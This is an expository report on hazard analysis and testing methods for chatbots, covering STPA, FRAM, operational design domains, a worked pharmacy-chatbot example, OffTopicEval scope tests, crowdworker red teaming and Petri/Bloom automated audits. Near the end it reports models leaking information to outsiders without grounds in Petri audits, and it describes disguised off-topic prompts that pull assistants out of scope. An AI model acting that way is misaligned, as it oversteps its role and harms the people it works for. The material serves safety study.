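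None of the three cases is a general-purpose chatbot. The image generator comes closest, since people can ask it for almost any picture, but the analysis was manageable because it covered only one output, a filmmaker's storyboard for a client. Rismani and colleagues found nine unsafe control actions, including a client giving vague goals and a filmmaker writing a prompt the model can't interpret. The analysis is useful to filmmakers, but it would not cover a person using the same image generator to fake a photograph for an insurance claim.

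A chatbot company could probably use PHASE to analyse its own development process much as Rismani and colleagues did, because it too will have late requirements and outdated filters. But it would have to analyse the use of the chatbot one use at a time, starting from a list that somebody has to write. The analysis of development might show that nobody checks the health filter after a model change, but it would not identify crash diets for people with eating disorders as something the filter should catch.

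STPA also represents every human interaction as control or feedback, which Rismani and colleagues acknowledge captures social influence and shared decisions poorly. This may matter little for a brake controller, but some people talk to a chatbot every evening as they would to a friend, and a diagram of commands and feedback leaves out much of what could go wrong in those conversations.

### A chat assistant that recommends hiking trails

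Hong and colleagues tried hazard analysis on something closer to a general-purpose chatbot. They based their example on a product they chose because it looked harmless, an assistant that runs inside ChatGPT and recommends hiking trails. The assistant follows standing instructions from its developer and fetches trail information from the website AllTrails. As far as the researchers knew, it had no safeguards beyond those instructions and ChatGPT's own.

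They used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to help with the analysis. They began with a list of 20 stakeholders, including hikers, the app's developers, local businesses and the organisations that manage trails. They derived 145 losses from what each stakeholder values, then identified 1,159 hazards, which are states of the system that could lead to those losses. This step took a few minutes and cost less than two dollars in model use. The model then merged similar hazards while a person decided how broad each merged entry should be, which reduced the list to 50.

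The list is uneven. One loss is "lack of personalization", and a hazard that leads to it is that the system "does not support user customization", which is nearly the same complaint. Another of the 50 hazards is the lack of a central dashboard. But the list also includes the hazard that the assistant recommends trails "in ecologically sensitive areas or during hazardous conditions", which could get someone killed. Hong and colleagues give this as an example of a hazard they would not have anticipated without systematic analysis. A mountain-rescue volunteer would have thought of the hazardous conditions almost immediately, but this hardly weakens their argument because few software teams include such a person.

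The merging also had a drawback, because trampled wildflowers and a hiker caught in a storm now share one entry although they need different safeguards. The assistant could use a map of protected areas to steer hikers away from the flowers, but it would need current weather reports to keep them safe from storms.

Hong and colleagues then designed safeguards for three of the 50 hazards: poor personalisation, the missing dashboard, and users' inability to withdraw consent to the use of their data. They did not choose the trails in hazardous conditions. Any three hazards would have served their purpose of illustrating the method, but a real team could easily spend its time in the same way, because the list does not separate hazards that involve deaths from lesser ones such as the missing dashboard.

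The method worked better when the team applied it to their own safeguards. They had proposed a dashboard for an operator to monitor the system. When they asked how this could fail, they realised that nothing ensured anyone would check it regularly or keep paying attention after too many false alarms. They added automated alerts, a procedure for reducing false alarms, and a person to check in with the operator every month. In an ordinary project, the team might have considered the problem solved once the dashboard existed.

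They write that the analysis quickly became "unmanageable", particularly once they went beyond the severe losses that safety engineers traditionally consider. They also warn that without technical support it can feel like paperwork for the sake of compliance. The harms, they say, ranged from far-fetched to worth attention.

Hong and colleagues report no comparison between their list of 1,159 hazards and harms that later happened to people who used the assistant, so it is unknown how many of the hazards ever occurred or what the list missed. The assistant is also easier to analyze than ChatGPT because it has an intended function, helping hikers, which allowed the analysis to identify trail managers as stakeholders. Someone analyzing a chatbot that might be asked about anything would not know to include them.

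### Looking for harm in ordinary variation

While STPA looks for inadequate control, Erik Hollnagel's Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) examines how people do everyday work, including the adjustments and trade-offs they make to get it done. These make the work vary from day to day, usually without harm. Occasionally, several ordinary variations coincide and reinforce one another, and this "resonance" can cause an accident without anyone failing.

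Sujan, Slater and Crumpton (2025), in *How can large language models assist with a FRAM analysis?*, describe four steps. The analyst identifies the *functions*, meaning the activities that make up the work, then describes how the performance of each one varies. After that, the analyst examines how the functions depend on each other and looks for ways to monitor and control the variation. Each function can have six *aspects*. One of their examples is the route to an emergency CT scan in an English hospital, where someone has to decide how urgent each request is. For that function, the aspects might be:

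- input: the request for a scan
- output: a decision about its urgency
- precondition: enough clinical information about the patient
- resource: an available radiologist
- control: the guidelines on urgency
- timing: how soon the decision has to come

The output of one function becomes an aspect of another. For example, the decision about urgency is an input to scheduling, so a late decision delays everything after it.

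Sujan and colleagues explain why that decision might be late. The radiologist also has to write reports on earlier scans, and may prefer to finish a complex one without interruption. The time it takes to prepare a patient varies, depending on whether the patient is conscious and how much the emergency department has already done. If a difficult report, an unconscious patient and a busy emergency department coincide, an urgent scan may be dangerously late even though everyone has behaved sensibly. An FMEA would probably not find this, because there is no failed component to list.

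FRAM is attractive for chatbots because their replies vary even when they are working properly. In the diet example, the user might describe their eating differently from day to day, the memory feature might leave an important detail out of its summary, and the chatbot might be stricter in some replies than in others. Each variation is ordinary, but together they could turn a cautious plan into a harsh one. A list of bad replies would miss this hazard because it can arise without any single reply being bad.

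But FRAM depends on knowing how people really do the work. A hospital analyst can watch the radiologists, and the route to the scanner has about a dozen functions. Before release, a chatbot company can watch only testers, and after release the activities to analyze include nearly everything people do with text. FRAM could suit a study of one established use, such as diet advice, but it is no better than STPA for listing the uses.

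### Language models as hazard analysts

Much of the published work that combines chatbots with STPA or FRAM uses a chatbot to analyze some other system, though this is easy to miss from the titles. In *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, Kaya, Bovell, Sujan and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT and Google's Gemini complete STPA and FRAM analyses on their own. They evaluated the chatbots as analysts and did not analyze the hazards of either one. ChatGPT generally gave fuller answers than Gemini and kept better to the required format. But neither applied systems thinking, meaning attention to how the parts of a system affect one another, or built properly on its answers to earlier prompts.

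Using a model to draft the list of hazards is attractive because hazard analysis is slow. *From “ChatGPT, list hazards” to reliable hazard identification*, by the German research institute Fraunhofer IKS, describes expert workshops and several rounds of review as the usual way to get a sufficiently complete list. If the model's first draft were good, the experts could spend their time correcting it.

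Researchers began testing ChatGPT on hazard analysis soon after it appeared. In *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models* (2023), Qi, Zhao and colleagues used STPA with ChatGPT to analyze an automatic emergency brake and an electricity demand management system. They concluded that ChatGPT's work could be inadequate without human intervention, but that experts working with it might do better than experts alone. *Using ChatGPT for STPA* (2024), a set of slides on MIT's STPA website, is less encouraging. It compares ChatGPT with motivated people learning the method. ChatGPT ignored criteria from the handbook until the instructor asked for them, then ignored them again later in the same chat. When corrected, human learners often understood the whole method better, while ChatGPT made the smallest change that would satisfy the instructor.

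Sujan and colleagues give more detail, although their aim was to explore ways of using the models, not to measure performance. They asked Google Bard, the predecessor of Gemini, to list the functions in the CT example. It produced eight sensible ones but left out how the patient gets from the emergency department to the scanner. A researcher who knew the hospital process noticed the gap, and Bard then added three functions, including the assignment of a porter. When asked about variation, Bard mostly listed errors, misunderstandings and breaches of protocol, and largely missed the trade-offs that FRAM is meant to find. The researchers suspect that its answers tended to reflect traditional ideas about safety because more has been written about them.

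They also asked Bard to criticise its own work from several points of view. Its responses as an experienced radiographer covered patients' anxiety, language barriers and staff shortages, all of which matter in practice, but its suggestions as an independent safety expert were mostly generic.

Sujan and colleagues' other example was aircraft entering a runway when they should not. The team had little expertise in air traffic control and used ChatGPT, with the GPT-3.5 model, to see whether it could supply the background knowledge. It listed 14 functions and four safety issues, which they found useful as a starting point. But this time nobody on the team was well placed to spot an omission like the missing porter. They conclude that a model will inevitably leave gaps, and that analysts who lack knowledge of the field need to consult someone who has it.

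Bard and GPT-3.5 were far weaker than the models of 2026 at following instructions and keeping track of a long conversation, so current models may not make the same errors. Spotting gaps is likely to remain a problem for longer. A better model leaves fewer gaps, but a reviewer may find them harder to notice in an otherwise excellent draft.

Later work has therefore put more structure around the model. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues, 2025) presents free software that divides STPA into separate tasks, several of which a language model can help with. Full automation also still seems some way off for HAZOP. *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?* (2026) ends by calling for field-specific training and better reasoning to make such studies more reliable.

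Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, observe that researchers in this area analyse aircraft, infusion pumps and brakes, but never the tool that does the analysis. Such a tool can cite a nonexistent safety standard or produce a requirement too vague to test. Tetteh and colleagues built an STPA tool and used it to analyse itself.

In their tool, a language model writes the losses, hazards and control structure freely. The software then creates an empty slot for every combination of controller, control action and type of unsafe control action. Five controllers with three control actions each and four types would produce 60 slots. The model has to fill each slot with an unsafe control action or explain why none applies, so it can't accidentally skip a combination. But if the model leaves a controller out of the control structure, the software creates no slots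 for it, and the finished table still looks complete.

Tetteh and colleagues applied STPA to the tool and identified hazards such as a report emailed with errors still in it, or a system description doctored to steer the analysis. From these hazards they derived eight principles for the parts of the tool around the model, in addition to 21 for the content of the analysis. They then tested whether the tool would produce the same principles when it analysed its own design. With two strong Anthropic models, it produced all eight principles for the parts around the model and 18 of the 21 for content. With a weaker pair, it produced only three of the eight and 12 of the 21.

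This result is less impressive than it sounds, because the software counts a principle as present if certain phrases appear in the text. The figures therefore show what the analysis mentions, not how good it is. When Tetteh and colleagues had a language model judge the same output, its judgments agreed only moderately with the phrase search (a kappa of 0.39, where 0 is agreement by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). They also report that an earlier jump to full coverage disappeared when they repeated the experiment under controlled conditions.

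They had a clearer result on the tool's behaviour. Adding the 21 content principles to the model's instructions raised its average safety score from 1.03 to 1.85 on 20 adversarial test cases that they had not used to write the principles. General instructions to be helpful, harmless and honest produced no similar improvement. This suggests that specific instructions help a model avoid known mistakes, such as inventing a standard, but it does not show that the tool finds more real hazards. All the measurements come from the people who built the tool.

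### Dependence on the analyst, cost and long lists

The results of all these methods depend on who carries them out, and Rismani and colleagues add that PHASE is flexible enough for a careless analyst to leave people out. They think writing the losses down first at least makes omissions visible. That seems right for a list of ten losses, where a reader can easily notice that autonomy is missing, but a missing context is much harder to notice in a table of thousands of cells.

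They recommend that several analysts with different backgrounds work separately and compare their lists. Their own study does not test this, since the lead author did most of the analysis and the co-authors reviewed it. Comparing lists is also difficult. When Tetteh and colleagues compared analyses by different models, the first version of their software matched entries by identifier and reported total disagreement, because the models had given the same controllers different names. The next version divides the number of words two entries share by the number of distinct words in both together, and counts a match if the result is above 0.4. For example, "physician does not order blood culture" and "doctor fails to request blood test" describe nearly the same mistake. Without filler words, they share only "blood" out of eight distinct words, which gives about 0.13, so the software would not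 match them. A comparison by meaning gave match rates 43 to 61 percentage points higher for most kinds of entry, although Tetteh and colleagues regard that as an upper bound. If two teams of human analysts compared their lists, someone would likewise have to judge whether each pair of similar hazards was a match.

Cost is a weaker objection than it used to be, at least for large companies. PHASE reports that its lead author spent 10 to 12 hours on the STPA for each boundary in the image-generator case. At that rate, analyzing the hundred most important uses of a company's chatbot would take 1,000 to 1,200 hours, or 25 to 30 weeks for one full-time analyst. OpenAI could easily afford that. The estimate leaves out preparation, which took eight interviews and a workshop with 15 people for the image generators, and months of regular meetings for the insulin algorithm. A company would also have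 to repeat some of the work for each new model. Even so, money is probably not what stops large developers. Few managers reward a team for preventing accidents, and practitioners in interviews cited by Hong and colleagues said that they would need more incentives and more support from managers.

A language model can list hazards cheaply, but people still have to read them. At the trail assistant's rate, a hundred uses would produce about 116,000 hazards for less than 200 dollars. One person spending a minute on each would need about 48 weeks of full-time work to read them, and would still have to decide what to do about them. Merging hazards shortens the list but risks hiding a severe one, such as a hiker's death, behind a minor one involving wildflowers.

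The length would matter less if the methods included a way to decide which hazards to deal with first. PHASE does not cover setting priorities or writing requirements, and Hong and colleagues leave both to the developers' judgement. One option is to rank the losses and give each hazard the rank of the worst loss it can lead to. This works well for the trail assistant, where it puts hazardous conditions far above the missing dashboard, but less well for a general-purpose chatbot. A condition counts as a hazard if it would lead to a loss in bad enough surroundings, and with more than a billion users, someone is usually in such surroundings. Wrong advice about medicines, diets, ladders, mushrooms or electrical wiring can lead to a death, so all of these hazards would rank at the top. To separate them, the company would need at least a rough idea of how often people ask about each one and act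 on the answer.

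## The case for limiting the use before analysing it

Hong and colleagues could analyse the trail assistant because its developer had decided what it was for. Some safety engineers conclude that every chatbot needs a defined use before anyone tries to list its hazards. They regard safety as a property of a system in a particular use. The weight-loss plan is harmless to one reader and dangerous to another, so nobody can show that the program that wrote it is safe in general. In their view, nobody can show that a product is safe until someone has defined its use.

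Heidy Khlaaf, who led the Codex hazard analysis, calls the evaluation of general-purpose models "intractable" without a defined range of uses, because they have too many applications (*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, 2023). She points to aviation, where regulators certify a particular aircraft design against specific requirements. They have no procedure for certifying a generic vehicle for every purpose, and she thinks demanding the equivalent for AI is unproductive.

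Khlaaf also objects to equating safety with *alignment*, the effort to make an AI system's goals and behaviour match human values. Engineers call a statement of what a system should do a requirement. Safety concerns the harm that may follow even when the system meets its requirements, as with the weight-loss plan.

### The hazard analysis of Codex

Codex was built to write code, so it had something close to a defined use. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) summarised OpenAI's hazard analysis of Codex, and Khlaaf and colleagues published the full framework a year later.

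In capability tests, Codex could handle two or three interdependent variables but had difficulty with four or more. It could often write a single function, but not a large program with many parts. The team then looked for hazards from six sources: applications, alignment, product design, law and regulation, defence and security, and economic and environmental effects.

Below "catastrophic", their scale of severity has three more grades. "Critical" includes manipulation or discrimination that could put several people in hospital, and serious errors that affect many people. "Major" covers injuries or serious errors that affect a few, and "minor" covers those with no lasting harm. Each combination of severity and probability leads to a decision:

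| Severity | Frequent | Probable | Occasional | Remote | Improbable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | stop | stop | stop | executives decide | review |
| Critical | stop | stop | executives decide | executives decide | review |
| Major | stop | executives decide | executives decide | review | review |
| Minor | review | review | accept | accept | accept |

("Review" means that the risk is acceptable once management has reviewed it.)

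One hazard was that Codex tended to add more bugs to code that already contained one, which could expose the software's users to attack. The team graded this hazard as critical and probable, which meant stopping operations. They proposed tools that check code for errors, extra training to block malicious suggestions, and better documentation. With these controls, they lowered the probability to "occasional", which left the decision to executives. They gave no measurements to support the lower grade.

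The regrading of the weapons hazard is odder. The controls included a cap on the number of requests, and the team then lowered the severity from catastrophic to major but left the probability unchanged. A cap might slow a malicious group, but it would not make the finished weapon less deadly. The change made no practical difference, because both grades lead to a management review.

The bug hazard is much more useful to a designer than "the model gives harmful information" would be. The analysts could be this precise because they knew that the user was a programmer with a half-written file open. But even Codex was not entirely limited to programming. Khlaaf and colleagues list the possibility that people would use its code completion to produce ordinary text, with all the problems of a general language model.

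### Operational design domains

A year later, Khlaaf criticised her own team's framework. She wrote that its six sources of hazards were too general to guide a systematic search, and that it was unclear how to apply the framework to models with many applications. She proposed to fix this with the operational design domain, a concept borrowed from automated driving. A carmaker might limit a car's domain to motorways in clear weather. Evidence that the car is safe there does not show whether it is safe on city streets in snow, and the car needs some way to respond when it starts to snow.

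Roads and weather mean little to a language model, so Khlaaf drew up five categories for AI:

- the application, such as health, law or journalism
- the people involved, including those whom the data describe and those who label it
- the "vector", meaning the part of the system through which a hazard arises, such as the training data or the user interface
- protected characteristics, such as age, disability, pregnancy and health status
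- assets that the organisation needs to protect, such as data and money

The assessor chooses an application, then goes through the other categories and looks for hazards that arise when they interact. In one of Khlaaf's entries, the application is health and the system classifies photographs of skin. Combining "training data" with "race" prompts the assessor to ask whether the data include enough people with darker skin. If not, the system may mistake skin cancer for something harmless. Khlaaf wants a separate assessment for every intended use, even where the same hazard appears in several, because its causes and consequences may differ.

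The prompts would lead someone assessing a diet chatbot to consider health status, but not eating disorders in particular. The method does not explain how to estimate likelihood, which Khlaaf leaves to other research.

### A pharmacy chatbot

Suppose a British pharmacy chain wants a chatbot on its website. It might write this domain:

- Users: adult customers asking about medicines that the chain has supplied to them or their children
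- Topics: opening hours, orders, and the contents of the manufacturers' leaflets for those medicines
- Languages: English and Polish
- Actions allowed: look up an order, request a repeat prescription, or pass the conversation to a pharmacist, but never recommend a medicine or change a prescription
- Outside the domain: say that it cannot help and pass the conversation to the pharmacist on duty

An analyst can do much of the analysis from those five lines. One hazard is that a parent has a dose in millilitres for the wrong strength of medicine. Liquid paracetamol for children comes in two common strengths in Britain, 120 mg and 250 mg per 5 ml. A five-year-old's usual dose of 240 mg is 10 ml of the weaker liquid. But 10 ml of the stronger liquid contains 500 mg, more than twice as much, and repeating that for several days could damage the child's liver. The unsafe control action is that the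 chatbot gives a dose before anyone has established which bottle the parent has. The company can require the chatbot to identify the product from the order and show the leaflet's dosing table unaltered. Testers can then check every medicine that comes in more than one strength, because the pharmacy has a list of them.

The last line of the domain creates a different hazard, because a customer who needs urgent help could be left waiting until morning for a reply. For example, someone writes at eleven at night that they have taken their heart tablets twice and feel faint. The chatbot correctly treats this as outside its domain and passes the conversation to the pharmacist on duty, but the shop is shut. The company therefore has to require a different response outside opening hours, one that gives emergency numbers and does not promise a reply. The analyst can find this hazard because someone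 wrote down what the chatbot should do with requests outside the domain.

The STPA table also becomes manageable. For "the chatbot gives a dose", the analyst might choose five variables with two values each: the language, whether the patient is an adult or a child, whether the product has several strengths, whether the customer takes other medicines, and whether the shop is open. That makes 32 contexts and 128 cells, the same as for the train door. The analyst could still leave out pregnancy, but a pharmacist reading a table of that size would probably notice the omission.

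### Chatbots that answer from an organisation's documents

The pharmacy would probably use *retrieval-augmented generation*, in which software searches a set of documents and a language model writes an answer from the results. Many public-service chatbots work this way. Stanley and Lettie (2024) wrote *Emerging Risks and Mitigations for Public Chatbots* for MITRE, a non-profit organisation that does research for the US government. They started from 135 entries in a public database of AI incidents and kept the 52 in which a chatbot's output led, or could lead, to a specific harm. They derived ten categories of risk from these incidents and collected 30 ways to reduce the risks.

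Several of the chatbots already had narrow uses. Air Canada's chatbot misinformed a customer about discounts for bereaved travellers, and a tribunal ordered the airline to pay more than $600. New York City's chatbot for businesses reportedly told users that landlords could refuse tenants with housing vouchers. The National Eating Disorders Association shut down its chatbot after the chatbot gave weight-loss advice to people seeking help for eating disorders.

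In all three cases, the harmful answers were on topic, so limiting the chatbot's use did not prevent them, but it should have made them easier to foresee. Anyone analysing a chatbot for people with eating disorders would put weight-loss advice near the top of the list of hazards, whereas someone analysing ChatGPT might never reach it. Supporters of limits can fairly say that these organisations chose a use but did not analyse it well enough.

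Stanley and Lettie also describe ways to limit how much of an answer the language model writes. A company can return approved text for high-stakes questions, as with the leaflet's dosing table, or let the model change only the style of approved text. It can also use the model to help draft answers that people approve before release, so that no model runs when the customer asks. Writing approved answers takes work, however, and Stanley and Lettie warn that it may be hard to identify all the high-stakes questions, as the pharmacy must do before it can reserve approved answers for them.

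Another MITRE project tries to spare analysts from starting with a blank page. Charnetzki and Pomales (2025), in *Hazard Analysis for RAG-LLM Systems*, present a reference model for retrieval-based systems, made for a testing office in the US Department of Defense. They used STPA and published lists of AI risks to derive six scenarios:

- a malicious user obtains malicious content
- a user puts the system to an unauthorised use
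- an innocent question produces unacceptable content
- a poor answer goes unnoticed
- a user notices a poor answer but cannot correct it
- a user relies on the system too much or too little

The analyst places these scenarios on a diagram of the work that the system will support. An AI specialist rates how likely each scenario is to occur for technical reasons, and people who know the work rate how much damage it would do. In a fictional example about business analysts, only the scenario in which a poor answer goes unnoticed is rated high on both. The team would then test whether the search finds the right documents, whether the answer is faithful to them, and whether users notice when it is not.

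Six scenarios are much easier to discuss with a manager than the trail assistant's 1,159 hazards, but they are also very broad. A wrong dose and a wrong closing time are both poor answers that could go unnoticed, and the analyst can tell which one could injure a child only by considering the pharmacy's domain.

### Intended use in medical-device law

Medical-device law already works roughly as Khlaaf recommends. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates a product as a medical device based on its intended use, such as diagnosing or treating a disease. Its reviewers then weigh the benefits and risks of that use. For example, they consider whether the product replaces ordinary care or adds to it, and whether patients need a prescription.

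In November 2025, FDA asked its outside advisers about generative AI for mental health. According to the *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025), the agency had authorised more than 1,200 medical devices that use AI, but none for mental health that use generative AI. The advisers therefore discussed a hypothetical product, which the *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) describes as a prescription chatbot that gives therapy to adults with major depression who are not already in therapy.

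The advisers thought such a product could give more people access to treatment, especially in rural areas. They wanted clinical trials, a plan agreed with a clinician for worsening symptoms, and a label stating the intended use and its limits. They also wanted monitoring after release to stop the product's function from drifting from that use.

The agency then changed the intended use in three steps. First, people with a diagnosis could get the chatbot without a prescription. Next, it would diagnose and treat depression by itself, and finally it would do the same for several conditions related to sadness. The advisers considered all three significantly riskier than the prescription version, and the last the riskiest. Without a clinician, the software would have to rule out other illnesses, judge severity and detect suicidal thoughts, which they did not believe current systems could do reliably.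 The underlying model could be identical in all four versions, but the advisers could still rank their risks because each description specified who would use the product and what a clinician would do.

### People who use general chatbots anyway

The chair of that meeting began by setting aside widely available general-purpose AI tools, but several speakers brought them up anyway. Two researchers told the committee that people widely use general language models for mental-health support, and that many chatbots falsely claim to be licensed therapists. A representative of the American Psychological Association described a grey area of products that companies market for one purpose and people use for another. *Paranoid Android*, a commentary on the meeting by the law firm AGG, identifies the key question as whether mental-health chatbots should count as medical devices at all.

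This is a serious problem for the view, because if the duty to analyse a use depends on what a company claims, the company can avoid it by claiming less. A start-up that calls its chatbot a treatment for depression needs clinical trials, but a much larger company can offer a chatbot for "anything" and state in its terms that it does not provide medical advice, even though far more depressed people talk to it every night. Terms and disclaimers do little to change this. Stanley and Lettie cite controlled research that did not find the expected benefits from disclaimers, and suggest that cautious wording within the answers may work better.

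Supporters can reply that regulators should look at known use as well as claims. Once a company knows that many people use its product for therapy, it should either analyse that use or prevent it. This seems right, but it changes the method. The company now releases the product, finds out what people do with it, and then extends the domain, instead of defining the use before release.

Some companies resist even that. A psychologist speaking for Slingshot AI, which makes a chatbot for stress and relationship problems, argued that well-designed "wellness" products are low-risk and need no strict new rules. Diana Zuckerman of the National Center for Health Research told the committee that wellness and medical products overlap, and that a vulnerable user may move quickly from a mild problem to a crisis. If she is right, a domain that covers stress but excludes crises would be hard to maintain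 for the people who most need it.

### How well assistants stay within scope

A written domain is only useful if the chatbot keeps to it. *OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 21 assistants with narrow jobs, including a banking assistant and a medical appointment scheduler, kept to theirs. Each assistant was a language model with written instructions that set out its role, what it may and may not do, and a reply for questions outside its scope.

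Each assistant received 50 questions within its scope in English and 3,351 off-topic exam questions. The researchers then had another model disguise the off-topic questions as relevant ones. A patient might, for example, need the answer to a chemistry question before booking an appointment. Results for some of the models were:

| Model | In-scope questions accepted | Plain off-topic questions refused | Disguised off-topic questions refused |
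|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% | 95.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8% | 99.9% | 99.2% |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 98.4% | 63.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 96.7% | 98.9% | 37.3% |
| Qwen-3 (235B) | 99.1% | 99.3% | 28.7% |
| Llama-3.3 (70B) | 99.6% | 69.7% | 4.2% |

Lei and colleagues combine these figures into one score, 2*AR*/(*A* + *R*), where *A* is the acceptance rate and *R* is the average of the two refusal rates. For GPT-5, *R* is about 80.9 and the score is 89.0, which seems high given that it answered more than a third of the disguised questions. Even the plain questions matter at scale, because an assistant with GPT-5's refusal rate on them would answer about 160 of every 10,000.

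After a human-resources assistant built on Llama-3.3 answered one disguised off-topic question, its refusal rate for plain off-topic questions fell from 99.6 to 53.0 per cent. The rate barely changed for some other models, but all five models tested became worse at refusing disguised questions.

A reminder after each question to go back to the instructions raised Llama-3.3's refusal rate for disguised questions from 4 to 85 per cent, with little effect on legitimate ones. The same reminder made Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite refuse 94 per cent of disguised questions, but it then accepted only 57 per cent of legitimate ones, which is too few for a pharmacy chatbot to be viable.

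These models date from 2025 or earlier, and the tests restricted them with instructions alone, whereas a real product may also have separate filters. Most of the exam questions are harmless. Lei and colleagues argue that an assistant that answers a forbidden but harmless question has lost control and may fail on dangerous ones too. That is plausible, but a model might answer forbidden algebra questions and still refuse questions about overdoses. The pharmacy's hard cases are also much closer to the edge of the chatbot's domain, such as a customer who asks whether to take the tablets with some that her sister gave her. Exam questions give little idea of how often the chatbot would handle such cases correctly.

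The company could learn more by checking real conversations against the instructions. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) does this with a deployed chatbot in a randomised trial, and notes that health researchers routinely check that patients received a treatment as intended.

Limits on actions are much easier to enforce than limits on topics. If the pharmacy's software gives the chatbot no means of changing a prescription, no request can make it do so. But a chatbot can cause harm without special access. Air Canada's chatbot cost the airline money because a customer relied on what it told him, and the pharmacy's chatbot could still tell a customer to take the wrong dose.

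### What a narrow product gives up

Many people like general chatbots because they have problems that do not fit one category. At the FDA meeting, Nicholas Jacobson of Dartmouth warned against rigid rules that tie a product to a single diagnosis, since patients often have several conditions at once. His own chatbot, Therabot, reduced symptoms of depression, anxiety and eating disorders in a randomised trial in which staff read every message for safety. A domain can therefore be wider than one task or one illness and still be narrow enough to study. However, Therabot required specially written training material and extensive expert review, and few uses of a general chatbot will receive that much attention.

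A large company could define a separate domain for each major use of its chatbot and analyse each one. It would then have to either block all other uses, losing much of what customers pay for, or allow them without analysis. Conversations also cross from one domain to another. A teenager who starts with chemistry homework may be asking about overdoses ten minutes later, and the software would have to detect the change before it could apply the right safeguards.

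Refusals can also move a risk to another product. Suppose a customer asks the pharmacy's chatbot at midnight whether she can drink wine with her new tablets, and the leaflet does not cover it. The chatbot correctly refuses to answer, so she asks ChatGPT instead. She then gets her answer from a product with no such domain, even if the pharmacy's hazard analysis was complete and its chatbot worked perfectly.

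## The case for searching for harmful behaviour by testing

Nobody can work out from a control diagram how ChatGPT will answer a customer who asks about drinking wine with her new tablets. The obvious way to find out is to ask the same question and read the reply. People who favour testing want developers to do this on a very large scale before release, and to look hardest for replies that could do harm.

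The case for testing starts from the fact that developers have to run a language model to learn what it does, as Khlaaf and colleagues did with Codex. Even then, some of its behaviour is hard to explain. *WeirdChat* (Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues, 2026) catalogues strange replies from six models that anyone can download. One model recommended baking soda for dirty grout and then made a sexual advance to the user. Another answered in Russian when asked a question in English about an overcrowded lifeboat, and the researchers, at the non-profit laboratory Transluce, do not yet know why. An analyst filling in an STPA table would be very unlikely to list a question about grout as a context for sexual harassment.

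Testing also gives firmer evidence than a list of hazards does. Each of the trail assistant's 1,159 hazards was a guess about what could happen. A tester who gets a harmful reply has an actual example and the prompt that produced it. She can send that prompt a hundred times to see how often the replies are harmful, then do the same after the developers think they have fixed the problem.

### Red teaming by crowdworkers

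*Red teaming* means deliberately trying to make a system behave harmfully so that its developers can find and correct the behaviour. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes an early and unusually large effort at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. The researchers paid 324 US crowdworkers to try to get an assistant to say "obnoxious, offensive, and harmful things". The workers received a few suggested topics but otherwise chose their own. After each message they saw two possible replies and picked the more harmful one, judging for themselves what counted as harmful. They made 38,961 attempts and rated about 35 per cent as successful.

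Afterwards, the researchers used one of the models to place similar conversations close together on a map, then read each cluster to look for patterns. Many attacks predictably sought offensive or discriminatory remarks, but one small cluster contained subtle attempts to obtain misinformation, and another was about cruelty to animals. Reviewers then labelled a sample of 1,000 conversations using a list of 20 topics. They chose "Other" so often that Ganguli and colleagues doubted any fixed list would be complete.

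The attempts still had large gaps. About 50 people made 80 per cent of them, and some workers, who earned more by finishing faster, reused one template for insults. None of the attacks involved writing code, although the models had been trained on some code. In their own informal testing, the researchers found a successful type of attack that the released data did not contain.

The results were also limited because the crowdworkers were asked to make the assistant behave badly, whereas a person who asks for a fast weight-loss plan only wants to lose weight.

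### How an automated audit works

Language models can now do much of the testers' work. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) introduced free software in which one model tests another. An audit of the weight-loss case might go like this:

1. A person writes a *seed instruction*, which describes a situation to create. It might ask for a student who wants to lose ten kilos before a wedding, reports her meals and weight every day, and only gradually reveals that she is skipping most meals.
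2. A model called the *auditor* plays the student. It invents her details, writes her messages and simulates any outside tools the chatbot tries to use. It can also return to an earlier point in the conversation and try a different message.
3. The chatbot under test, or *target*, replies to the student.
4. A *judge*, which is also a language model, reads the conversation and scores it from 1 to 10 on each of a set of criteria, citing the passages behind each score.
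5. People sort the conversations by score, read the most worrying ones, and revise the seeds.

In the first published trial, Anthropic ran 111 seeds on 14 target models. Five models each served as auditor for every seed and as judge for every conversation, which produced 555 conversations and 2,775 sets of scores per target.

In one of the more surprising findings, some models playing an employee with access to a company's files tried to report the company to outsiders for wrongdoing. They sometimes did so even when the files explicitly said that the activity, such as dumping clean water in the ocean, was harmless. Anthropic suspects the models were partly responding to a story that sounded like a scandal.

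Petri has grown since then. Anthropic handed it to Meridian Labs, a non-profit that evaluates AI, in May 2026, as Mitchell reported in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* (2026). Meridian Labs' current documentation, *Inspect Petri*, lists more than 170 seeds and 38 criteria, with up to 30 turns per conversation. A full run typically takes a few hours.

Petri is meant for exploration. Once testers know which behaviour worries them, they can measure it with Bloom, a companion tool from Anthropic. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes four stages. A model reads a description of the behaviour and explains what would count as an example. It then invents scenarios that might produce the behaviour, a model plays the user in each scenario, and a judge scores the conversations. The main result is the share of conversations that score at least 7 out of 10.

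Gupta and colleagues used Bloom to measure four behaviours, including going along with a user's delusions, in 16 models. They ran three sets of 100 conversations for each behaviour in each model, or 19,200 in all. Designing and generating the tests took only a few days. Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom* documents a version in which Bloom generates the seeds and a scoring guide from a description of the behaviour, and Petri runs the conversations.

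### Searching for the context

Someone using Petri still has to think of the student on a diet. Transluce has worked on programs that find the situation themselves. It trains models called *investigator agents* to write prompts that lead to a given behaviour. *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* treats this as a problem in probability:

P(prompt | behaviour) ∝ P(prompt) × P(behaviour | prompt)

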